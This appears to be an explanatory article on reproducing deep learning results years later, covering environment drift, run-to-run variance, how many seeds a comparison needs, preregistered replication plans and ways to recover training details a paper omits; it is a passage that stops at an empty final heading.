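# Reproducing deep learning results after the software and hardware have changed

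## What it means to reproduce a deep learning result

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers that a program tunes on examples. The evidence in a deep learning paper is usually a score. For example, a new network might label 79% of a set of test images correctly, when the best earlier network labeled 78% correctly. Reproducing the result means training the new network again and checking whether it gets the same score, or at least still beats the earlier one. A few years after publication this often fails, sometimes for reasons unrelated to whether the paper's claim was correct.

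### A training run

An image classifier is the standard example. Its authors start from a collection of labelled images, which they split into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set for the final score alone. The adjustable numbers, the weights, start at random values. The program feeds the network a batch of training images, measures how wrong the answers are (the loss), and passes the result to the optimizer, the rule that changes the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

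$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L_B(w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $L_B$ for the average loss on batch $B$, $\nabla L_B$ for the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The step repeats many thousands of times.

Hyperparameters are settings that somebody chooses before training, mostly by trying several values. They include the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the training set (epochs). A random-number generator supplies the starting weights, the order of the images and any random cropping, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. A different seed gives a slightly different network and so a slightly different score. The spread of scores over repeated runs is the run-to-run variance. Even with the same code, data and seed, repeated runs on a GPU, the graphics processor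 that does most deep learning arithmetic, often produce different networks. This is called nondeterminism.

In March 2018 the programmer Pete Warden described a typical machine learning project in a scenario he called optimistic. A researcher copies data-loading code from an older project and points it at a folder of images, some of which a colleague may have deleted. She edits the code while jobs are running, fixes a bug halfway through a long run, and starts another run from half-trained weights. At the end she releases whichever weights scored best, and the code that produced them may no longer exist. Often she could not reproduce the model herself. Even with the original author's help, Warden wrote, reproducing a model can take months.

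### The layers under the research code

Research code is a thin top layer. The stack is everything beneath it.

| Layer | What it does | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Research code | Defines the network, the data handling and the training loop | The paper's authors, often nobody after publication |
| Python and its packages | The programming language, with libraries for arrays, images and so on | Separate groups of developers, package by package |
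| Framework (PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX) | Computes the gradients and turns network operations into work for the GPU | The PyTorch Foundation and outside contributors; Google for the other two |
| CUDA and cuDNN | General tools for computing on GPUs; fast routines for neural networks | NVIDIA |
| Driver | Connects the operating system to the GPU | NVIDIA |
| GPU | Does the arithmetic | NVIDIA, in most research |

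Research code usually stops changing when the paper comes out, but what it runs on keeps changing. Python has a new version every year. PyTorch moved from quarterly releases to one every two months in 2026, as PyTorch (2026) announced with version 2.10. Version 2.15 came out on 28 October with 3,117 commits (separate changes to the code) from 583 contributors since 2.14, according to PyTorch (2026). CUDA changes at a similar pace. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2025) for version 13.0 are dated 7 August 2025, and by October 2026 the company had released 13.4. For drivers, NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* lists a new-feature branch at least every three months, a production branch twice a year with one year of support, and a long-term branch with three years of support. One long-term branch, R535, reached its end of life in June 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit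 Versions*.

The layers also constrain one another, which is a large part of why old code is hard to run. PyTorch's compatibility table lists the Python versions and the CUDA and cuDNN builds that go with each release. PyTorch 1.12 worked with Python 3.7 to 3.10, but PyTorch 2.15 needs 3.11 or later, according to *다음 주 출시되는 PyTorch 2.15부터 Mac GPU 지원 강화* (2026) on the Korean user forum PyTorchKR, so no single Python version can run both.

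Newer software also drops support for older hardware. NVIDIA removed its Volta generation of GPUs from newer versions of cuDNN, so PyTorch's developers could not update cuDNN without dropping Volta too. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains why they did so for one set of builds. The remaining set lost support in autumn 2026. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announced that 2.14 would be the last release with ready-made packages for Volta and the two generations before it. Owners of the V100, a Volta card that was a common research GPU in 2019, must now stay on 2.14 or compile PyTorch from source.

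The driver causes less trouble. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*, programs built against an old CUDA version keep working on later drivers. But the same release notes report that from CUDA 12.6 Update 2 until 13.4 Update 1, a matrix-multiplication routine could return wrong output on some recent GPUs for certain matrix dimensions. Changes in the stack that break old code or alter its results are called environment drift.

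### Rerun, port and reimplementation

A replication, in the broad sense, is any attempt to obtain a published result again. A rerun executes the authors' code. A port is that code translated into another framework or a much newer version of the same one. A reimplementation is new code written from the paper's description.

A rerun tests the narrowest claim and usually takes the least effort. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, points out that running the same code on the same data confirms a hypothesis only for that code and that data, and that repeating the run on the same hardware has little if any value. On a different computer with different libraries, a rerun tests whether the result depended on the original stack. It cannot show that the original code was free of bugs, because it runs the same code. If a rerun fails, an incomplete description in the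 paper is unlikely to be the cause, provided the released code produced the original result (in Warden's scenario it may not have).

A port also keeps the authors' logic but replaces the underlying numerical routines and default settings. If the score stays the same, it did not depend on one framework. If the score changes, either the translation contains a mistake or the framework mattered, and it takes work to tell which. *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (Ravi, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites a team that could not reproduce a small network's performance when porting it from TensorFlow to PyTorch or the reverse, even with the same seed and datasets.

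A successful reimplementation is the strongest evidence for a result, since the effect has then appeared without the authors' code. Failure is much weaker evidence against it, because the replicator may lack a detail that the authors never wrote down. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers for a 2019 study, and the ones he could not reimplement may still be correct.

The materials the authors release determine which types of replication are possible. Gundersen labels a replication R1 if it uses only the paper's text, R2 if it uses text and code, R3 if it uses text and data, and R4 if it uses all three. Using more of the material makes a replication easier but its finding less general.

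### What counts as the same result

Gundersen also separates three levels at which a reproduction can agree with the original: outcome, analysis and interpretation. Suppose a paper compares a plain network on handwritten digits with a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. The outcome is the label each network gives each test image, the analysis gives the error rates, and the interpretation is the paper's conclusion that the convolutional network is better.

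- The result is outcome reproducible if the replication yields the same labels, image by image.
- It is analysis reproducible if the labels differ but the same analysis, the error rate, leads to the same conclusion.
- It is interpretation reproducible if the analysis differs too, for example because the replicator uses another accuracy measure, and the conclusion still holds.

Old deep learning results can rarely be reproduced with identical outcomes. Checking for identical outcomes requires the original outputs, which only 4% of AI studies share, according to a count cited in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022). New hardware generally prevents identical outcomes anyway. For a paper from 2019, the realistic target is the analysis level, which requires deciding how close the numbers must be. The margin, the largest difference that still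 counts as agreement, is of little use unless the replicator sets it in advance.

Researchers use "reproducible" to mean several things. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers on the subject and found eight different concerns, from rerunning code to choosing between models. Official definitions also conflict. If a second team reimplements a method and tests it successfully on the original, public dataset, the Association for Computing Machinery calls the result a "replication", because the second team used nothing that the original team supplied. The US National Academies reserve "replicability" for studies that gather new data and "reproducibility" for the same data and the same code, so the case fits neither. A table by Ravi and colleagues labels a result from the same data and different code "robust". To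 understand a claim that a paper has been reproduced, readers therefore need to know what was run and what was compared.

### Why replications fail

Gundersen and colleagues list 41 design choices that can make a result irreproducible. For someone trying to reproduce one old paper, most of these choices fall under six causes, only some of which get worse as the paper ages.

When people can't reproduce a result, they usually suspect missing information first. In a survey of 400 algorithms from two leading AI conferences, which Ravi and colleagues cite, 6% of the authors shared code and a third shared data. Ravi's team had this problem when retraining an image network, even though the network's principal author was on the team. They found no hyperparameters for one of its three datasets, so they used those of another. More information is lost over time as authors forget details and links die.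 In one large sample of links from paper abstracts, the median web page lasted 9.3 years.

*Environment drift*, which programmers call bit rot, is purely a matter of time. The replicator can install old library versions to run the old code unchanged (backporting), or edit the code until it runs on a current stack (modernization). Many people hope to avoid the choice with a container, a packaged copy of the whole software environment. Raff and colleagues caution that this works only for a while, since the container software and the hardware under it change too. A container can also preserve a bug. Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) found in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility* that a container the TensorFlow team released in July 2022 contained a cuDNN bug that NVIDIA had fixed in June 2021.

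*Hardware and arithmetic* make results harder to reproduce from the start. Computers round every sum, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and a GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary. These differences grow over a long training run. Coakley and colleagues ran three small example programs, set up to be deterministic, five times each on every combination of 13 processors and four software environments, for 780 results in all. Accuracy on two of the programs varied by more than 6% across environments, partly because of the cuDNN bug. Accuracy on the easiest program, digit recognition, hardly changed. Age matters here mainly because the original GPU is no longer available.

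*Hyperparameters* suit the setup in which they were tuned. The old values may work poorly with a different batch size or framework, and then they need to be tuned again in the new setup. The original search is seldom easy to repeat. Gundersen and colleagues cite a survey which found that researchers at two major conferences in 2019 and 2020 tuned around 45% of hyperparameters by hand. Age matters only indirectly, because it forces the change of setup.

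*Chance* can make a result hard to reproduce even when the software and hardware haven't changed, because the published score may come from a lucky seed. Gundersen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 16 identical training runs ended with test accuracies between 9% and 99%. That case is extreme, since a run at 9% has plainly failed to learn, but a spread of about one percentage point is enough to hide the improvements that many papers report.

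Finally, *the original result may have been wrong*. Gundersen and colleagues point to five cases in which performance far above the previous best came from data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training. Rerunning such code faithfully will reproduce the inflated score.

### A classifier from 2019, rerun in 2026

This case is invented, but the problems in it are common. In early 2019, a team publishes a new pooling layer, a part of the network that shrinks the image. They report 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a public set of small images in 100 categories, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network. In late 2026, an engineer who wants to use the layer reruns the code on one new GPU.

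The link to the prepared data is dead, and neither the paper nor the code records how the authors rescaled the pixel values, so the engineer guesses. The script then stops before training begins because it contains the argument `async=True`, and `async` has been a reserved word in Python since version 3.7. One edit fixes this. A less obvious problem is that the script advances the learning-rate schedule before the optimizer's step. That was the right order until PyTorch 1.1, but in later versions it skips the first value of the schedule. Using the original software versions would avoid both problems, but PyTorch packages from early 2019 contain no compiled code for the new GPU. Because the underlying arithmetic is different, the engineer cannot get identical results.

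An engineer raises the batch size from 128 to 1,024 to fill a larger GPU but leaves the learning rate unchanged. Accuracy reaches only 74%, because the network now takes an eighth as many steps, each about the same size as before. With the batch size back at 128, accuracy is 78.4%. Two more seeds give 78.7% and 79.3%, so the published 79.2% looks like an achievable result from a good run.

The engineer only now reads the evaluation code, which measures test accuracy after every epoch and keeps the best figure. It therefore uses the test set to pick the model. The 78.0% for the ordinary network came from an earlier paper that did not do this. At the final epoch, the new layer averages 78.1% over the three seeds, and the ordinary network, trained the same way, averages 78.0%. The result reproduces under the paper's original analysis, at 78.8% against 78.0%, but under a sound analysis the layer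 makes no visible difference, and a careful colleague could have found that out in 2019.

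## Choosing the claims to test and the number of runs

The engineer in the invented case chose what to compare only after seeing the results. The same three runs could have counted as a success, because one beat the published score, or as a failure, because their average fell 0.4 points short. A replicator can avoid this ambiguity by choosing the claims to test and working out how many runs each one needs before running anything.

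### Four kinds of claim

Papers rarely list their claims, so the replicator has to extract them, mostly from the abstract and the main results table. Nearly all of them are of four kinds. For the pooling layer they might be:

| Kind of claim | Example | What to expect on a new stack |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | The network with the new layer reaches 79.2% on CIFAR-100 | May move in either direction |
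| Ranking | The new layer beats ordinary pooling | Should hold if the gap is large compared with the run-to-run variance |
| Size of a gap | The new layer adds 1.2 points | The sign should hold, but the size may shift |
| Shape of a curve | The benefit grows as the network gets deeper | The direction should hold, but the depth at which the curve bends may not |

An absolute score can easily change on a new stack because it depends on every layer. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) noticed that different GPU models and PyTorch versions gave different results, so they ran all the deep learning experiments in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* on one PyTorch version. A ranking of two methods is safer because any effect the stack has equally on both cancels out. The ranking can still change if only one method calls a faulty routine, or if the learning rate happens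 to suit one method better in the new setup.

Time and energy are among the absolute scores most likely to change with the hardware. Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, retested a training trick that he and others had proposed in 2018, which takes several optimizer steps in a row on the same batch. He had to use more than one type of GPU, so he computed each ratio between methods from runs on a single type and never pooled seconds or joules across types. The number of steps the ordinary method needed to reach a fixed loss agreed to within about 10% between an old T4 card and a recent Blackwell one. He did not measure whether the ratio between the methods was also similar on the two cards.

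Splitting a paper thoroughly into claims produces far more of them than anyone can test by retraining. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a system that broke 20 papers into 2,190 small claims, about 110 per paper. It reproduced 79.8% of the qualitative claims, only slightly more than the 76.6% of quantitative claims it reproduced.

The usual way out is to test the central claim on the smallest experiment that can show it. The instructions in *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that reproduce papers, spell out the steps:

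1. State the central claim in one sentence.
2. Find the sentence in or near the abstract that makes it, and the table or figure that carries the headline result.
3. Among the experiments that demonstrate the claim, take the cheapest one with a clear metric and dataset.

The experiment that needs the least compute may test a weaker claim than the paper makes. If the pooling paper claims that its layer helps large networks on large images, CIFAR-100, whose images are small, is the wrong dataset for testing that claim. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for agents replicating papers from that conference, requires a separate page for each claim. The page records the scale of the replication relative to the paper, and a scaled-down run must be labeled "toy".

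Some claims have no evidence to replicate. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, 28 of which contain a total of 73 claims about a particular part of the model. Only 19 of the claims came with a comparison that changed that part and held model size, data and training length fixed, and 34 came with no comparison at all. Testing one of those 34 requires a new experiment, and a negative result would not contradict any published number.

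### Reading the original evidence

The claims a replication can confirm depend on how the researchers got the original result, and many papers do not report this. Joelle Pineau surveyed 50 reinforcement learning papers from 2018 and found that only 20% gave the method for choosing hyperparameters and 5% used a significance test. If a paper does not give the number of runs, it is prudent to assume there was only one.

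A published score from several runs may be their average or the best of them. For roughly normal scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of five runs is on average $1.16\sigma$ above the mean, and the best of ten is $1.54\sigma$ above it. If the published score is the best run and $\sigma = 0.3$ points, a faithful replication that reports a mean will fall short by an average of about 0.35 points for five original runs or 0.46 for ten.

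The number after a "±" is just as ambiguous, because it may be a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation describes how far single runs scatter. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, describes how uncertain the mean is. If five runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.13, and a replicator who mistakes it for the standard deviation will plan only a fifth of the runs needed. The formula for the standard deviation also matters when there are few seeds. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) points out that dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the standard deviation of three runs 1.22 times larger. NumPy divides by $n$ by default, and PyTorch divides by $n-1$.

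Finally, the replicator needs to know which data the authors used to select the model. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, written for a language-processing conference, asks authors to report the validation score beside each test score. If a paper reports no validation scores, the authors may have selected the model on the test set, which the replicator can usually check in a few minutes by reading the evaluation code. If they did, the plan should contain two claims, one under the original analysis and one under a sound analysis.

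A flawed ranking of methods can reproduce perfectly. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a post on a statistics blog, describes Kapoor and Narayanan's case study of four political science papers on predicting civil war. All four papers reported that machine learning beat logistic regression, an older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the ranking in each paper, but found data leakage in all four. After they corrected it, machine learning still beat logistic regression in only one.

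### Where run-to-run variance comes from

On a fixed stack, a score has four main sources of variation: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, the split of the data into training and test sets, and chance in the hyperparameter search. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) measured each source separately on five tasks: classifying small images, marking objects in photographs, two language tasks with the pretrained model BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to certain immune-system molecules. For each of the first three sources, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. For the hyperparameter search, they ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each of three common methods. The experiments took about eight GPU-years.

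The data split caused the most variance. Initialization generally caused less than half as much. Data order caused about as much variance as initialization, and so did hyperparameter search on average. So the common practice of varying only the initialization captures a small part of the total variance.

The split matters so much largely because test sets are finite. If a network has true accuracy $p$ and the test set holds $N$ images, the measured accuracy varies around $p$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For 79% accuracy on 10,000 images, that is 0.41 percentage points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched the variation they observed in their classification tasks.

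A replicator who uses the original test set avoids most of the noise from the choice of test images, because both results are measured on the same images, but the conclusion is narrower. Knopov and Shvai (2026) show in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that with a shared test set, the spread across seeds measures only the uncertainty about the result on that test set. Running more seeds cannot show whether one method merely happens to suit those images. The official split is therefore the right choice for checking a published score, but checking that a method is better in general requires new splits or other datasets.

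Each of the remaining sources of variation between runs produces nearly as much spread alone as all of them do together. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 100 times per source, with the data split and hyperparameters fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when they varied initialization, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for random changes to the images and 0.22 for nondeterminism in cuDNN. Varying all of them at once gave 0.26, whereas independent sources of that size would together give about 0.47. This happens because training amplifies even tiny differences. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced nearly as much variability as the other sources. Varying one seed that controls all the random choices is therefore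 enough, and fixing some of those choices will hardly reduce the spread.

Hyperparameters are harder to deal with. A full repetition of an experiment would include a new search each time. In the 2021 paper, 100 such repetitions took 1,070 hours, against 21 hours for one search followed by 100 training runs. The cheap version has a flaw that extra runs cannot cure. If runs share a setting they share its luck, and the variance of their mean is

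$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

where $k$ is the number of runs and $\rho$ the average correlation between them. The first term vanishes as $k$ grows and the second does not. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initialization, even 100 cheap runs were at best as precise as two full repetitions. When they varied everything except the search, the cheap runs were worth between two and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task, at no extra cost.

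### What variance does to rankings

Two years earlier, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, tested how often a ranking of networks stays the same when the seed changes. They trained ten well-known image networks on six datasets with ten seeds each, once with a single set of published hyperparameters for every network and once with a separate search for each network on each dataset. Then they drew one seed at random per network, ranked the networks, and repeated this 1,000 times. The study used the equivalent of more than 7,000 full training runs.

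On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that nearly every network classifies almost perfectly, the ranking of the networks varied widely from one seed to the next. On CIFAR-100 it was much steadier. Tuning each network separately made little difference to either result. The study also checked the known claim that a 2016 revision of the residual network beats the original design. The revision ranked higher over all datasets together, but the original sometimes won on CIFAR-10, and the two were level on CIFAR-100. This was not a clean test of the claim, because the networks were much shallower than those in the 2016 paper. It does show that a ranking can be right on average and still fail on the one dataset a replicator picks.

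The 2021 paper estimated error rates for such comparisons by simulating pairs of methods with the variances it had measured. The usual rule counted one method as better only if it led by a fixed gap, which the paper set at about two standard deviations to match a typical published improvement. With one run per method, this rule detected a nonexistent improvement about 10% of the time and missed a meaningful one about 75% of the time. Averaging 50 runs reduced false alarms to below 5% but raised misses to about 90%. The paper's own criterion, which requires one method to beat the other in at least 75% of paired runs, reduced misses to about 30%, with about 5% false alarms.

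### How many runs

The number of runs follows from the spread $\sigma$ of single runs and the smallest gap $\delta$ that matters. The difference between two means of $n$ runs each has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. By convention a difference counts as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which keeps false alarms at 5%. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $\delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives the runs per method:

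$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ points, detecting a gap of 0.5 points takes 6 runs per method (5.6 before rounding up). A gap of 0.3 takes 16, and a gap of 0.1 takes 142. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs because the formula divides by the gap squared. The formula also treats $\sigma$ as known. If the replicator estimates it from the same runs, each method needs about one more run.

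Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, is noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds and a 2-point gain about 99. Few replicators can pay for that many runs, and too few seeds can make a sound result look like a failure. In an example from the appendix of *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a five-seed comparison on a noisy task failed to separate the new method from its rivals. The team then calculated that if the rivals' worst-case results were 1.5 times those of the new method, five seeds would detect the difference with probability 0.33, ten with 0.69 and fifteen with 0.84. A comparison with fifteen seeds separated the new method from every rival.

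The least reliable input to the formula is $\sigma$. It can come from the paper, if a standard deviation is reported, or from a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. A much smaller pilot is nearly useless. When Knopov and Shvai estimated the spread from two runs per method, the 95% range for the number of runs they needed was 4 to 3,542. They advise using a high estimate of the variance so that the experiment is not too small.

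Pairing can save runs. The replicator trains both methods with the same seed and data split, then analyzes the difference in score within each pair. The number of pairs needed is $n = (1.96+0.84)^2\sigma_d^2/\delta^2$, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences. Pairing saves many runs when the two methods share something that affects both scores similarly, such as the split. Sharing only the starting weights between two different architectures helps little.

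The choice of metric also changes the number of runs needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of network on a simulated navigation task. The comparison needed 93 seeds to detect a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that had learned a skill, judged yes or no from the learning curve. Comparing final success rates needed far fewer. When a paper's claim concerns the shape of a curve, testing a number computed from the curve, such as the area under it, therefore takes fewer runs than testing a yes-or-no label.

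Showing that two scores agree within a margin takes slightly more runs than showing that they differ. For two methods that are truly equal, Knopov and Shvai derive a formula in which the factor 15.7 becomes about 17 and $\delta$ is the margin. With $\sigma = 0.3$, a margin of 0.5 needs 7 runs and 0.3 needs 18. They do not trust the formula below five runs. In their case study, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of confirming agreement, and an 80% chance required twelve.

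The precision of an absolute-score comparison is also limited by the original experiment, because the replicator can add runs only on the new stack. If the published figure is the mean of three runs with $\sigma = 0.3$, its standard error is 0.17, and even an unlimited number of new runs can reliably detect only a shift of about 0.5 points. If it is a single run, the limit is about 0.8 points. A ranking avoids this problem because the replicator trains both methods, which is a good reason to test the ranking first and treat the absolute score as a secondary check.

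### When only one run is affordable

One run per method can detect a large effect. If the standard deviation across runs is $\sigma = 0.3$ points, two single runs have to differ by about 0.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so they can test a claimed gain of 5 points but not one of half a point. Single runs give no estimate of $\sigma$, which has to come from the paper or from a version of the experiment small enough to repeat. If only two runs are possible and the claim is a ranking, one run of each method is more informative than two of the new one, because the published baseline was measured on a different software and hardware stack.

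*What Broke & Why* warns against using the variation between a single run's late checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) to set seed counts, because it differs from the variation between seeds. Evaluating the final checkpoint several times helps only slightly. In *Memory or a Clock?*, three evaluations per run lowered the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap from 43 to 36.

A smaller experiment with more seeds is often better. Fischetti first planned to train a model with 162 million parameters, which would have taken about 1,725 GPU-hours, and his free allowance was 30 hours a week. He cut the model to 49 million parameters and the data per run to a quarter, and he tested fewer learning rates and comparison groups. This reduced the estimate to 73 hours for three seeds, and he later ran eight. The smaller experiment couldn't support any conclusion about larger models. If a paper's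 claim is about scale, a smaller experiment can't test it, and the honest course is to do a single full-size run and report only whether it rules out a large discrepancy.

### Writing the plan down

All of these choices belong in a dated file before the first full run. For the pooling layer, a plan might read:

- *Main claim:* the new layer beats ordinary pooling on CIFAR-100 at the final epoch, with both trained on the new stack.
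- *Runs:* seeds 1 to 7 for each method. This is enough to detect 0.6 points, half the published gap, if $\sigma$ is 0.4.
- *Secondary claim:* under the authors' own analysis, the mean for the new layer lies within 1.0 point of 79.2%. The margin is wide because the published figure is probably a single run.
- *Hyperparameters:* the authors' values, with an equal tuning budget for both methods if the baseline fails to train.
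- *Exclusions:* a run drops out only if the machine fails, and the same seed then starts again.
- *Budget:* 14 runs of 3 GPU-hours, plus 8 hours for debugging. If the money runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

Each line prevents one way of getting the wanted answer by accident. Without a fixed margin, whether a 0.9-point gap counts as close depends on whether the replicator hopes for success or suspects the paper. Without a fixed number of seeds, it is easy to stop at the first run that matches. A replicator who keeps tuning until the score appears has shown that some settings produce it, which is a weaker finding than showing that the published method does. The budget line matters because it is hard to tell afterwards whether a replication failed or was left unfinished.

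Other sciences call this preregistration when the plan goes into a public registry. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences do not require it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap runs make a plan more necessary, because someone can try many settings until one works and the finished paper will not show it. Its proposed template therefore also includes a question about how much pilot testing took place. A plan makes a dishonest replicator's deception easier to catch, though it cannot prevent it.

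Before the confirmatory runs in his study, Fischetti registered the hypothesis, the target loss, the rules for excluding runs and a cap of eight seeds. He also set a limit on the spread, beyond which he would call the study inconclusive instead of negative. One exclusion rule, read literally, would have thrown out every result, so he recorded a narrower reading with a timestamp before analyzing the runs it affected. Another rule required him to adjust the target loss in a way that favored his hypothesis, so he kept the original target for the main test and reported the adjusted one beside it. He looked at the data twice before the end, and disclosed both looks and the extra experiments they had prompted.

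## Recovering training details the paper leaves out

The plan for the pooling layer assumes that the engineer can find the authors' hyperparameters. Papers usually give the learning rate and the number of epochs, but they often omit how the pixel values were scaled, the range of the starting weights and which checkpoint the authors scored. Guessing any of these makes the replication a slightly different experiment and can change the result.

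### Where to look

It makes sense to start with the sources that are easiest to check and contact the authors last, when only specific questions remain.

| Order | Source | What it can supply | Common trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper and appendix, in every version | Main hyperparameters, datasets, number of runs | Preprint and conference versions may differ |
| 2 | Configuration files and launch scripts | Exact settings for each experiment | Values typed on the command line usually override the file |
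| 3 | Commit nearest the submission date | The code as it stood during the experiments | Many authors upload a tidied copy months later |
| 4 | Library defaults of that date | Every setting that nobody wrote down | Today's documentation describes today's defaults |
| 5 | Repository issues, including closed ones | Answers to earlier replicators | An answer may apply only to newer code |
| 6 | Released logs and weights | What a run actually did | The weights may come from a later run |
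| 7 | Later replications | Settings that worked for someone else | One team's guess can pass for a fact in the next paper |
| 8 | The authors | Anything still missing | People forget |

The right commit to use depends on when a result was produced. Git can find the last commit before a given day (`git rev-list -1 --before=2019-03-22 HEAD`). Results in the submitted paper predate the submission deadline, but a number that first appears in the final version may come from code several months newer. Comparing the two versions of the paper shows which numbers were added after submission.

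If neither the paper nor the code specifies a setting, the original run used the library's default. For example, PyTorch's AdamW optimizer applies a weight decay of 0.01 (a slight shrinking of the weights at each step) unless the caller chooses another value, while its Adam optimizer applies none. Defaults change between releases and differ between frameworks, so the replicator needs the documentation for the version the authors used. If no requirements file lists the version, the best guess is the release that was current when the code was committed.

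Released checkpoints can contain training details that the paper omits. A PyTorch checkpoint that includes the optimizer's state lists the learning rate, momentum and weight decay when it was saved. Batch-normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network, also store a count of training batches. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so a batch size of 128 means 391 steps per epoch, and a count of 78,200 means 200 epochs. If the paper reports 200 epochs and the count is 156,400, each epoch had 782 steps, so the batch size was 64.

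Released weights can also show how the authors scaled the pixels, which the engineer could previously only guess. The engineer would evaluate the released network on the test images under each plausible scaling and see which one gives the published accuracy. This takes minutes and needs no training.

Later replications are scattered, but the ML Reproducibility Challenge (2026), a yearly event that began in 2018, is a good place to look. Two of the 16 papers accepted in 2026 examine the same fairness method, so a reader can compare how two teams handled the same missing details.

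When only the authors can supply a missing detail, asking in a public repository issue is better than emailing because others trying to reproduce the work can read the answer. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a conference that made such issues part of its code review. An AI agent compares the submitted code with the paper and drafts issues asking for clarification or repairs, which a human reviewer approves. The agent checks the code again after the authors respond.

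### When the sources disagree

Papers and their code often conflict. For *ReproBridge* (2026), AI agents compared papers with their code without running it, and recorded 238 contradictions. In one case the learning rate is $10^{-4}$ in the paper and $10^{-3}$ in the code. In another, the paper describes the loss as a distance, but the code squares it. Squaring makes the gradient grow with the error instead of staying the same size, so the two versions train differently. The audit did not measure how much any contradiction changed the results.

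To reproduce a published number, a replicator should trust the sources closest to the run that produced it. The best evidence is a log that ends in the published score, followed by a checkpoint that gives that score, the launch command and configuration at the dated commit, and the library defaults of the time. The paper's text ranks below these because somebody typed it by hand, perhaps from an earlier experiment. An author's recollection years later is weaker still, although the author may remember which of several configuration files to use.

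If the question is whether the method works as described, the paper's text takes precedence instead. A result that appears only with the squared distance is then evidence for a method that the paper does not describe.

Released code is also limited evidence of how a model was trained, because the published results may have come from a different version. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), an audit of software for spotting anomalous graphs, states that its findings about released code do not establish how the published results arose. Its tables label each piece of evidence as code, paper, history (commits and issues) or data, and mark a published value's origin as unknown when the auditors could not trace it. A replicator can use the same labels in their own list of settings, adding "guess" where needed.

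When two values remain possible, it is better to choose between them using a baseline trained for the paper than using the headline score. The replicator picks the value that brings the baseline closest to its published score, fixes it, and only then trains the new method. This would not work for the pooling layer, because the baseline score in that paper was copied from an earlier one.

### How much the released code covers

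Many papers have no public code to search. *Position* (2026) surveyed five major conferences and found public code for around half of the papers. It also cites another count that found public code for only 20% of papers at three of those conferences in 2024.

Even when code exists, it seldom covers everything. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, using AuditOwl, a program built on a large language model. They drew 100 empirical papers at random from the main track of NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. For each paper, an AI agent compared the paper's claims with the code in its repository. A separate pass then tried to refute each finding.

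AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers. It found 609 discrepancies in them, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and what the code does. AuditOwl located the code that produced every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. These papers were about a year old at most, so age explains little of this, and much of what a replicator finds missing in 2032 will have been absent since publication.

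Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings, drawn from 30 papers. They judged two (1.7%) to be incorrect and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. Given the sample size, the true share of incorrect findings could be as high as about 6%, which is still low. The check does not show how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed. Some papers outside the 8% may also have the code, since the agent may have overlooked it. A replicator can use such a report as a quick list of places to look.

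### What happens without the authors' code

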